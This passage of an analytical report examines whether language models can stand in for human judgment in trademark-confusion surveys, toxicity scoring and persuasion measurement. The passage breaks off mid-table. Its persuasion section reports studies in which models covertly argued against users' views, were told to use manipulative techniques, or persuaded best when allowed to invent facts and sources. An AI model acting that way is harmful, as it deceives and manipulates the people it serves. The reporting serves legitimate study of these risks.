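Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work. The models got some relationships right. For example, changing a profile from an ordinary employee to a manager shifted the answers by about the real difference between managers and other employees. But a simple classifier could tell every model's answers from the human ones almost perfectly.

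The researchers also fitted regressions to the synthetic answers and used them to predict outcomes for real employees not included in the fitting. The average $R^2$ was −0.14, compared with 0.28 for regressions fitted to human answers. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means the predictions were worse than using the average for everyone.

On the researchers' overall scale of similarity to human data, the best model scored 0.81. A statistical method without a language model scored 0.82 using only other employees' answers, and the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. The comparison is a little unfair to the language models because the statistical method needs human answers to the same questions, which nobody has when a new brand appears.

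*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models' answers with those in large surveys of social attitudes and values. No model predicted individuals' answers better than the strongest simple method based on demographics. The models also exaggerated differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest.

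### Why too little variation distorts a confusion rate

Synthetic respondents resemble each other too closely, which matters a great deal in a confusion survey because confused people are often a minority at one end of the distribution. It may not matter much if a company wants to know a product's average rating.

Suppose each consumer has an impression, from 0 to 100, of how likely it is that two products come from the same company, and answers "same company" if it exceeds a cut-off $t$ of 60. If impressions follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the share who give that answer is

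$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now suppose that a synthetic panel gets both averages exactly right but has only two-thirds of the human spread:

| | Average impression | People ($\sigma$ = 20) | Synthetic panel ($\sigma$ = 13.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed product | 40 | 16% | 7% |
| Control product | 20 | 2% | 0% |
| Net confusion | | 14% | 7% |

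The panel misses half of the confusion, and neither subtracting the control result nor using a larger panel helps. With 10,000 synthetic respondents, the margin of error on the 7% would shrink to about half a percentage point, which would make the wrong answer look precise. When most people are confused, the panel overstates the confusion. With an average impression of 70, 69% of people would answer "same company", compared with 77% of the panel.

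Two-thirds is a realistic figure, though the evidence for it is indirect. In the Lithuanian study, the standard deviation of one respondent's answers across the questionnaire was 0.79 for the models and 1.19 for people, but a confusion rate depends on variation between people. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) cites a study of political attitudes in which synthetic respondents with the same profile varied much less than real people do. If every 30-year-old nurse in the panel gives the same answer, the confusion rate only reflects which profiles the model treats as easily confused.

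Researchers can adjust a panel that has too many young people by giving their answers less weight. But as Tigre and Souto explain, this doesn't help if the model is wrong about how young people would answer. Fixing that requires real answers, such as those from the small human sample used in prediction-powered inference. Even then, a correction that improves the overall estimate can make estimates for subgroups less accurate. In one study they cite, the correction increased the error for women by 58.5%, which could matter in a dispute over a product that mostly women buy.

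### Planning a survey with synthetic respondents

In *Synthetic surveys as early-stage analytical tools for survey work in litigation* (Weemaes, Sappenfield and Giri, 2026), three consultants at the Brattle Group recommend that synthetic surveys help plan human ones "rather than serving as evidence". A legal team could use them to find ambiguous questions or decide whether a survey is worth commissioning. Brattle has a commercial interest in this advice, since its staff design litigation surveys and testify as experts, and would lose work if courts accepted synthetic respondents instead. The advice is still sound because, although a planning error costs money, a human survey can reveal it before a court relies on the result.

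However, because wording can change the result so much, a plaintiff's expert planning a survey could try hundreds of versions of a question on a synthetic panel and then ask real people only the most favourable one. This would work only if models react to wording as people do. Courts could guard against it by requiring standard questions like DeRosia's, or by asking experts to disclose their synthetic trials. Whether a court would admit the synthetic results themselves is a separate question of evidence law.

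### Reading decisions and predicting consumers

Language models are much better at reading what courts have said about confusion. In Thomas Reichert's study of 11,000 opinions, a model's readings had 97% agreement with a hand check. Two factors, the similarity of the marks and the relatedness of the goods, were enough to predict 93.5% of the outcomes in those opinions, according to Tushnet's notes in *IPSC Breakout Session 3*. When courts departed from these factors, it was often because the buyers were sophisticated or the defendant had acted in bad faith.

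An earlier study by Reichert covered about 4,000 decisions of the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, which officially considers thirteen factors. The same two factors predicted 99.37% of the outcomes, according to the abstract in Tushnet's *Reading list and comments* (2025). The published version, *Doctrine, Data, and the Death of DuPont* (Reichert, 2026), concludes that the full list of factors only adds noise.

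The model only recorded what judges had written about the marks, so these results do not show that it could predict consumers' confusion. Judges may also describe the marks as similar because they have already decided that confusion is likely. The legal scholar Mark McKenna raised a related objection, that other information shapes how similar the marks seem. Reichert replied that the study measured opinions, not the reasoning process. A court can also be wrong about consumers, so even a perfect prediction of its ruling would not measure their confusion.

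The same distinction matters for trademark offices, many of which compare new applications with existing marks. The International Trademark Association (INTA), which represents trademark owners and their lawyers, commissioned FTI Consulting to study how AI could help. INTA's *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Likelihood of Confusion Analysis* (June 2026) discusses which AI methods might suit each of the Board's thirteen factors. INTA knew of no office with a fully integrated AI system for this purpose, and it wants AI to assist examiners without replacing their judgment. The report's executive summary gives no accuracy figures.

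INTA describes the thirteen factors as a sliding scale on which none outweighs the others, which is hard to reconcile with Reichert's results. A system that gave them equal weight would probably predict the Board's decisions worse than one that used only two. An office would also have to decide whether the system should predict examiners' decisions or consumers' actual confusion. Examiners rely on the evidence in the file and their own life experience, and they don't normally survey consumers. A model trained on their past decisions would learn what examiners think confuses people, and an office would have to ask consumers to find out where the examiners are wrong.

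## Offensiveness and toxicity classifiers

An expert in a trademark case can survey buyers about a label, but online comments are too numerous to survey readers about each one. For most of the past decade, publishers, platforms and AI researchers have instead relied on Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives any text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. According to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, more than 1,000 partners have used the service, almost two billion times a day, and it helped the New York Times open three times as many articles to comments.

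### How readers' reactions became a score

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make someone leave the discussion. This is a perception criterion because it depends on how a reader would react. Jigsaw trained a model on comments that people had labeled. The model's score reflects how similar a new text is to comments that people called toxic, according to Conversation AI, the research project behind the model.

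The labels don't record whether any reader left. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic content from their feeds, so toxicity may keep some readers engaged. They also point out that the public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions let raters apply the label if only one of these was true.

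It is tempting to read a score of 0.9 as meaning that 90% of readers would find the comment toxic. But *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that only 50% of participants agreed with Perspective about content it rated 90% likely to be toxic. One possible reason is that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.9 is right nine times out of ten on that collection, which is odds of 9 to 1. On a forum where only one comment in ten is toxic, the odds before anyone reads a comment are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score gives odds of

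$$9 \times \frac{1}{9} = 1$$

or a probability of 50%. A forum can allow for this by choosing a higher cut-off. Researchers often chose one without reporting it, as Hartmann and colleagues found.

### A yardstick that changed

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of the papers and to remove toxic text from training data in 29. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have also used it for such purposes, according to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023).

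Using a toxicity classifier such as Perspective both to filter training data and to evaluate the trained model can hide the classifier's errors. If Perspective mistakes a harmless dialect for toxicity, filtering with it removes that dialect from the training data. The trained model will then seldom write in the dialect, and Perspective will rate its output as less toxic.

Jigsaw also retrained the model repeatedly, sometimes without announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether a language model will continue with something toxic. In 2020, 21,744 of the openings scored above 0.5, but in February 2023 only 11,676 did.

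They then scored the stored outputs of 37 language models from HELM, a widely used benchmark. Results changed for 13 models, which changed 24 positions in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd because the share of its outputs counted as toxic fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Recently added models kept their old results because the current version of Perspective had already scored them. The ranking had therefore partly reflected when each model was tested.

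The newer scores may well have been better, because Jigsaw retrained the model to fix known weaknesses. But if a regulator had set a limit of 0.5 in 2020, the rule would have become much more lenient within three years without anyone amending it. The loudness and readability formulas don't have this problem, because the law fixes the formula or the edition.

### The shutdown and the replacements

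Jigsaw will close its toxicity classifier, Perspective, on 31 December 2026 and won't help users move to another tool. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate toxicity tool. After the closure, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to check old results by scoring the text again. Researchers will still be able to compare new tools with Perspective, because Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts.

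No single service has taken its place. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with thirteen fixed categories, but its standard name always refers to the latest version, so its scores can also change without warning. Guard models are language models trained for moderation, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. Anyone can download these two and keep using the same version. They apply a policy written in ordinary language, so whoever writes the policy decides what counts as toxic. Other users give a general language model their own rules. A contributor to the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, wrote that customers already use such a feature because each community can adapt it.

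A rule is easier to see and change in a written policy than in a scoring model that Jigsaw trained. But the policy doesn't settle how to apply a word like "demeaning" to a particular post, which people disagree about.

### Why raters disagree

Raters sometimes disagree because they are careless or find both answers defensible, but some disagreement reflects lasting differences between people. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English, and five contained swearwords.

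The more a person agreed with a set of racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57). People who thought hate speech was harmful found the same posts more racist (0.53). The rater's race mattered less, with Black raters giving the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white raters giving them 3.59. A racially representative panel could therefore still give an unrepresentative answer if its members' beliefs were unusual.

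In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did, but Black and white raters did not differ significantly on these posts. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and 0.17 with those of people low in them. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so it is only weak evidence that Perspective's scores matched the first group's ratings more closely.

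Most datasets have too few raters per item to reveal such patterns, usually three to five. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets with far more. For the smaller set, 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups each rated all 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. After the researchers excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast, each conversation had 104 ratings. The larger set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in the United States and India.

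In the smaller set, the majority verdict differed from the verdict of Google's safety experts on 34% of the conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. The experts may have been stricter, but majority voting also contributes to such gaps, because a conversation that 45% of raters rate unsafe still counts as safe.

Even with 104 raters, some demographic groups are small. This DICES set has 23 Black raters. If half of them call a conversation unsafe, the estimate for Black Americans in general has a 95% margin of error of about 20 percentage points, even if the 23 are a random sample.

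### How a 60/40 split disappears

Suppose 100 people rate one post. Sixty belong to group A, and forty to group B, which the post mocks.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Not offensive | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Share who say "offensive" | 10% | 85% | 40% |

The majority label is "not offensive". A dataset that stores only this label doesn't show that 40 people disagreed, 34 of them in group B. A model that reproduces the label scores 100% on this post, although it contradicts 85% of the people the post mocks.

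The disagreement can also look like noise. Two raters from the whole pool agree about the post only 52% of the time, little better than chance, but two from group A agree 82% of the time and two from group B 74%. If the researcher hires five raters at random, as many projects do, the majority will call the post offensive in about three panels out of ten. Hiring more raters from the same pool makes the label more stable because it reflects group A's view more consistently.

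### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes making the choice of raters explicit. Its model learns how each rater in a dataset tends to label texts and predicts how that rater would label a new one, instead of learning a single label for each text.

The person running the system then specifies a jury, such as six men and six women with equal numbers of White, Hispanic, Asian and Black members. The system fills the seats with matching raters from the dataset and predicts their votes. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the typical result. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

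A twelve-person jury with six members from each group would cast 5.7 votes on average for "offensive" on the post in the table (6 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.85), so the post stays up. With seven members from group B, the average rises to 6.45 and the post comes down. The result of ordinary majority voting also depends on the mix of groups, but nobody chooses that mix deliberately, and it is set by who happened to sign up as a rater.

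Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for toxic comments. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the rater pool of a large toxicity dataset, and changed 14% of the classifications. The method also predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels.

Jury learning leaves the platform to decide which jury is right. The platform could try different juries until one gave the result it wanted, though publishing the jury's composition would at least let outsiders object. The method also needs data that link each label to a rater's identity, and its predictions for a small group may depend on a handful of raters.

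### Language models as judges of offensiveness

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general language models and four moderation tools, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, on slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed and use among themselves with pride or affection. At least five people from the relevant community had rated each of the 300 posts. No system reliably agreed with the raters, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

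The comparison is somewhat unfair to the moderation tools. The raters had to assume that the author belonged to the group, which a tool can't determine from the post alone. The researchers also counted any Llama Guard warning as a judgment that the slur was derogatory, although the warning could have been for sexual content. The general models, such as GPT-4o, were old by the time of the study. Even so, a platform that used one of these tools for moderation would often remove posts by the people it meant to protect.

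Older classifiers have a related problem with dialect. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a popular open model, gave texts in African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high on average as texts in standard American English. This ratio doesn't show how many harmless posts would score above a platform's cut-off. Language models haven't removed the concern. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) tested them as judges of toxicity in different dialects and concluded that their agreement with people most needed improvement.

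Models seem to do better at estimating how a large group would react on average. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models and people what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. For each of 120 comments, they compared these estimates with direct answers from at least 50 members of the group. The models' estimates were more accurate than those of individual people, including members of the group. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers.

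Three to five answers are a poor measure of a group's opinion. If 40% of women find a comment toxic, the share in a random sample of five will typically be off by about 22 percentage points, and in a sample of three by about 28. A model this accurate could help fill in missing ratings, but its predictions wouldn't be enough to establish whether a majority of women object to a particular comment. Amin and colleagues also found that letting models reason before answering could make them less accurate, because they began applying their own definition of toxicity instead of predicting people's reactions.

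### Prompting a model to take a group's view

If a model's default answer reflects the majority view, an obvious remedy is to tell it whose view to take. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 open-weight models and the judgments of 971 people. When not told whose view to take, the models gave answers closest to those of white and college-educated raters. The researchers then told the models to answer as a member of a particular group.

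Telling instruction-tuned models, the kind that chatbots use, to answer as a Black person moved their offensiveness ratings further from those of real Black raters. The average shift was equivalent to moving 30% of the ratings one step in the wrong direction on a five-point scale. The next table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each group's average rating differed from the overall average and how much the instruction changed the models' ratings.

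| Group | Real difference from the overall average | Change in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The models exaggerated a real difference between Black and other raters and showed a difference for women where none existed. The synthetic survey respondents in the previous section similarly exaggerated political differences.

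Whether naming a group in the prompt helps seems to depend less on the group than on the model's general error. On offensiveness, prompts that raised a model's ratings usually moved them further from people's. On politeness, the models' ratings started out too low, so prompts that raised them usually helped, even when the named group gave lower ratings than average. An auditor would do better to correct the general error with a sample of people's ratings.

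Other studies are more favourable to these prompts. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, gave five small models every combination of the facts each dataset recorded about its raters. The toxicity dataset recorded eight, and four of the five models did best with one to three of them. Mistral's kappa, for example, rose from 0.276 with no facts to 0.323 with the rater's politics and whether they were LGBTQ. No model did best with all eight. But there are 56 ways to choose three facts out of eight and only one way to use them all, so the best three-fact prompt had many more chances to do well by luck. On offensiveness, most models did best with no facts.

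*Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) found that Gemini 2.0 Flash identified hate speech more accurately when it played a member of the targeted group than when it played an outsider. This held for all six minority groups tested. The result doesn't necessarily contradict Occhipinti and colleagues, who compared models with the spread of opinion within each group instead of a single correct label. A role that makes a model more likely to flag posts can improve its accuracy without reproducing the group's opinions. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026) found that roles improved the classification of hate speech, but the simulated people did not match their real counterparts, and the models flagged too much whichever role they played.

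### Community standards and the Digital Services Act

Because American obscenity law relies partly on community standards, the same work can be obscene in one place and not in another. The Supreme Court explained in *Miller v. California* (1973) that people in Maine or Mississippi don't have to accept what people in Las Vegas or New York tolerate. A model that gives a picture the same score and uses the same cut-off everywhere can't apply this test. It could use a different cut-off for each community, but someone would have to find out from local people where to set each one.

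The internet makes it harder to say which community's standards apply, because a publisher can't easily keep a web page out of a particular state. Justice O'Connor argued in 2002 that online obscenity therefore needs a national standard. Even a national obscenity standard would cover only a small part of what Perspective measures. Most rude comments are lawful in the United States, so a platform that removes them is applying its own rules and can choose whose reaction matters.

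The EU's Digital Services Act lets platforms moderate content automatically, including by removing posts, but Article 15 requires them to regularly publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms must report accuracy for each official EU language. If a user complains about a decision, Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise the response, and the platform may not rely solely on automated means. Small companies are exempt from most of these duties.

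Figures for each language are useful because classifiers often work much better in some languages than in others. But they won't reveal a problem with a dialect, since a tool can do well on German overall and badly on one minority's German. The Act also doesn't specify whose judgment an automated decision has to match to count as correct. If a tool leaves up the post from the 60/40 example, its error rate on that post is 0% by the majority's standard and 85% by group B's. A platform could report either figure, so readers need to know whose judgments it counted as correct.

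### Whether a consistent score is easier to inspect

A defender of automated scoring can reply that human moderators don't apply a single standard either. A platform may employ thousands of them in different countries, and nobody can ask them all to judge the same post again. Anyone with access to a model can compare its scores for two sentences that differ in one word. This is how Jigsaw discovered that its early model rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw published the problem and tried to fix it. Other researchers found that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

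This is an advantage only if outsiders can test the same version that made the decisions. Perspective's unannounced updates made that harder, and its closure will make it impossible. Outsiders also couldn't explain the biases they found, because Jigsaw hadn't documented who labelled the training data. The newer tools are no more consistent with one another. *xList-Hate* (2026) notes that different language models often disagree markedly about the same content, so a platform that changes its model or rewrites its prompt may also change its standard. For outsiders to inspect its decisions, the platform would have to record the model version, prompt and cut-off used for each one.

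A consistent model also repeats its errors against the same people. If one moderator in ten takes offense at a person's dialect, the other nine will usually judge that person's posts fairly. If a model misclassifies the dialect as offensive, the same person may repeatedly have posts removed on every platform that uses the model.

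## Persuasiveness of AI-written messages

A message is persuasive if it changes what people think or do. Readers may not know whether a message has changed their mind, even though they can say whether a comment offends them.

Perceived persuasiveness is how convincing raters find a message, and actual persuasiveness is how much it changes its audience's views. The two can differ a lot. Suppose a city wants to build a cycle lane. Supporters might rate a stirring speech 9 out of 10, but it can't win them over because they already agree. Opponents might rate a dull page of accident figures only 5 out of 10, yet their support could still rise by eight points after reading it. A model judge that rates a message is scoring its perceived persuasiveness, so an auditor needs evidence that this score predicts the actual effect.

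### The standard experiment

Participants first rate their agreement with a claim, for example from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign some of them to a persuasive message or conversation and the others to a control condition, such as a chat about a neutral subject. Everybody then rates the claim again. The persuasive effect is the average change in the treated group minus the average change in the control group:

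$$\text{effect} = (\bar y_{T,\text{after}} - \bar y_{T,\text{before}}) - (\bar y_{C,\text{after}} - \bar y_{C,\text{before}})$$

If agreement rises from 50 to 58 among the people who saw the message and from 50 to 51 in the control group, the effect is 7 points. Subtracting the control group's 1-point rise removes the change that would have happened without the message.

These experiments need many people, because opinions vary far more than a single message moves them. Suppose the second ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points after allowing for the first. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two messages, a researcher needs about

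$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 15^2}{2^2} \approx 880$$

people per message. Testing 50 drafts would take 44,000 people, whereas a model could score all 50 in minutes.

### Anthropic's 2024 study

Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024) was an early attempt to automate the measurement of persuasiveness. The company chose 28 subjects on which few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim on each side. People and Claude models wrote arguments of about 250 words for these 56 claims. The study's 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument, and three people read each argument. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model at the time, changed readers' ratings about as much as arguments by people did.

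As a control, participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and hardly changed their ratings. This is a weak control, because people who are sure about the freezing point of water may still rate a claim about space ethics differently the second time, even without reading an argument. A group that rated the same 56 claims twice without reading anything would have been a better comparison.

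Anthropic also had models follow the same steps as the readers and found that the models' scores "did not correlate well with human judgments of persuasiveness". It suggested that models may favour their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read, or lack the social understanding the task requires.

The human measurements may also be partly responsible, since only three people read each argument. Suppose the true effects of the arguments have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and individual readers vary around them with a standard deviation of 1 point. Even a judge who knew every true effect would then have an expected correlation of only about 0.46 with the three-reader averages. Anthropic didn't publish its correlation, so it is unclear how far below such a limit the models fell.

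The most persuasive arguments overall came from a prompt that allowed the model to invent facts and sources. An AI judge that recognised the inventions would probably give these arguments lower ratings, but many readers evidently didn't notice them or didn't mind. This suggests a problem that adding more readers wouldn't solve.

### Predicting who changes their mind

Models do fairly well at predicting which arguments people will call convincing. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) used votes from online debates and found models on par with people. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people and a model chose the more persuasive of two arguments. Two people agreed only 56% of the time, while the model matched the human majority 72% of the time. This comparison somewhat favors the model, because a majority's choice is more stable than one person's. The model's choices correlated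 at 0.49 with the share of people who preferred each argument. These results concern only perceived persuasiveness, since neither study checked whether the preferred argument changed more minds.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared models' judgments with actual changes of mind on ChangeMyView. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark any reply that changed their view. The researchers matched each of 3,016 successful replies with an unsuccessful one to the same post. Eight models read the replies one at a time, played the person who had written the post, and said whether the reply had changed their view. The models were in effect synthetic respondents, but had no personal details about the person they were playing.

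Kappa ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, with GPT-5.5 scoring highest. Exactly half of the replies had succeeded, so a kappa of 0.18 means GPT-5.5 was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models agreed with each other much more than with the people they were role-playing.

The task may explain part of this failure. Whether a stranger changes their mind depends on things the post doesn't reveal, and some posters may not have marked replies that persuaded them. The study compares the models' predictions with the posters' own judgments, so it doesn't show whether another person could have predicted those judgments better.

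The models also erred systematically. They preferred replies that stayed close to the original post, while people were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in material the post hadn't mentioned. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded people 42% of the time but the models 24%. That comparison rests on about 60 replies, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

The wording of the prompt mattered even more. Chen and colleagues also asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the poster. The published error rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite imply the following:

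| | Playing the poster | Observing the poster |
|---|---|---|
| Share of replies it called persuasive | 80% | 20% |
| Share of its answers that were right | 54% | 53% |

The true share was 50%. An auditor using this model to count persuasive messages could therefore quadruple the count by changing the prompt, with almost no change in accuracy to show which prompt was better. All eight models shifted towards predicting that people wouldn't be persuaded.

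### What the text leaves out

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI and human persuaders. In four experiments, 6,923 participants chatted by text with a person or an AI model without being told which. The first three concerned British policy questions. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, got paid time to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

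| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Crowd workers who had done best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | about 13 points |

In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

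The models normally replied in under a second with about 300 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The limits changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A judge reading a transcript would see how long the messages were but not how quickly they arrived.

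The average number of checkable factual claims per conversation, as counted by an automated system, explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between 13 groups of persuaders. This supports automated measurement, but the averages covered hundreds of conversations, so the result is much weaker evidence about any single message. Counting only the accurate claims explained 75% of the variation. A judge that penalised false claims might therefore predict persuasion worse than one that counted all claims.

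The count may also fail when the outcome is behaviour. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that effects on attitudes and on actions can be uncorrelated, and that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act.

People's beliefs about who is speaking also affect how easily they are persuaded. In experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person and others to an AI system. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people assumed that a machine's position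 was fixed, so they saw little point in disputing it. A judge that scored only the persuader's messages could not detect this effect.

Evidence conflicts on whether a conversation with an AI model is more persuasive than a single message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with a model was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a single message written by the same model. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found little advantage for interaction or for tailoring messages to the reader. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier comparisons and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans, but the results varied much more between studies than chance would explain. So a finding about one format, model or topic may not apply to another.

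The effect also depends on when researchers measure it. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the models nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

### Open and covert persuasion

Participants in these experiments agree to have the conversation, but persuaders outside a study can't count on that. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a less artificial situation, with 3,160 people in three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an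 ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot could argue only when users raised the subject, so the two groups probably differed in how much argument they received as well as how openly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that concealment weakens an argument, but it shows that a high persuasiveness score for a conversation is poor evidence of its effect on people who may never have that conversation.

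Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. If a chatbot moves people by 13 points but only 5% of the public will talk to it, average opinion moves by 0.65 points. An advertisement that moves people by only 2 points but reaches 60% of them has nearly twice the effect, 1.2 points. A judge that sees only the text can at most estimate acceptance. Limited reach may help explain why Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no real-world evidence of the strong effects seen in experiments.

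### How developers use model graders

Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro sensibly divides the work between models and people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) separate propensity (how often a model uses manipulative techniques) from efficacy (how much it changes beliefs and behaviour). They used a language model to measure propensity and tested efficacy on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

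The participants either discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini, or read information cards that also favoured one side. Gemini had a hidden goal in every conversation. In one version the researchers instructed it to use manipulative techniques, and in the other they left out that instruction and told it not to deceive. They recorded whether participants' views changed and whether participants then signed a petition, asked for advice or gave up part of a bonus.

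The researchers used a model grader to detect eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. They had compared its labels with human labels on 499 of a model's replies. They used it only for the policy conversations, because they hadn't validated it on the other two subjects. The grader detected at least one technique in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when Gemini didn't.

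On public policy, both versions changed more minds than the cards did. The researchers detected no significant difference between the two versions, although the grader counted more than three times as much manipulation in one as in the other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while disparaging other people was associated with more. These associations may not be causal, since Gemini might have used guilt mainly when a participant was already resisting.

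In 22 of 24 comparisons, people in India responded differently from people in Britain or the United States. A grader that gives a text the same score in every country can't reflect these differences.

Hackenburg and colleagues used automated tools in a similarly limited way. They used software to extract claims and check them against the web, and GPT-4 to screen out inattentive participants. They still measured how persuasive each side was by people's own answers and donations.

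### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. The central part of Article 5(1)(a), as quoted by Inside Privacy, covers systems that influence people subliminally, deliberately manipulate them or deceive them, if the aim or effect is to materially distort their behaviour. The European Commission published guidelines on the Act's prohibitions in February 2025.

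The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains how the guidelines divide up the ban. Somebody must market or use an AI system that employs one of these techniques. The technique must aim to distort behaviour materially or have that effect, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision and leading them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The distorted behaviour must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Finally, there must be a plausible causal link between technique, behaviour and harm. A model judge can help with some of these elements much more than with others:

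| Element | What a model judge can do | What other evidence is needed |
|---|---|---|
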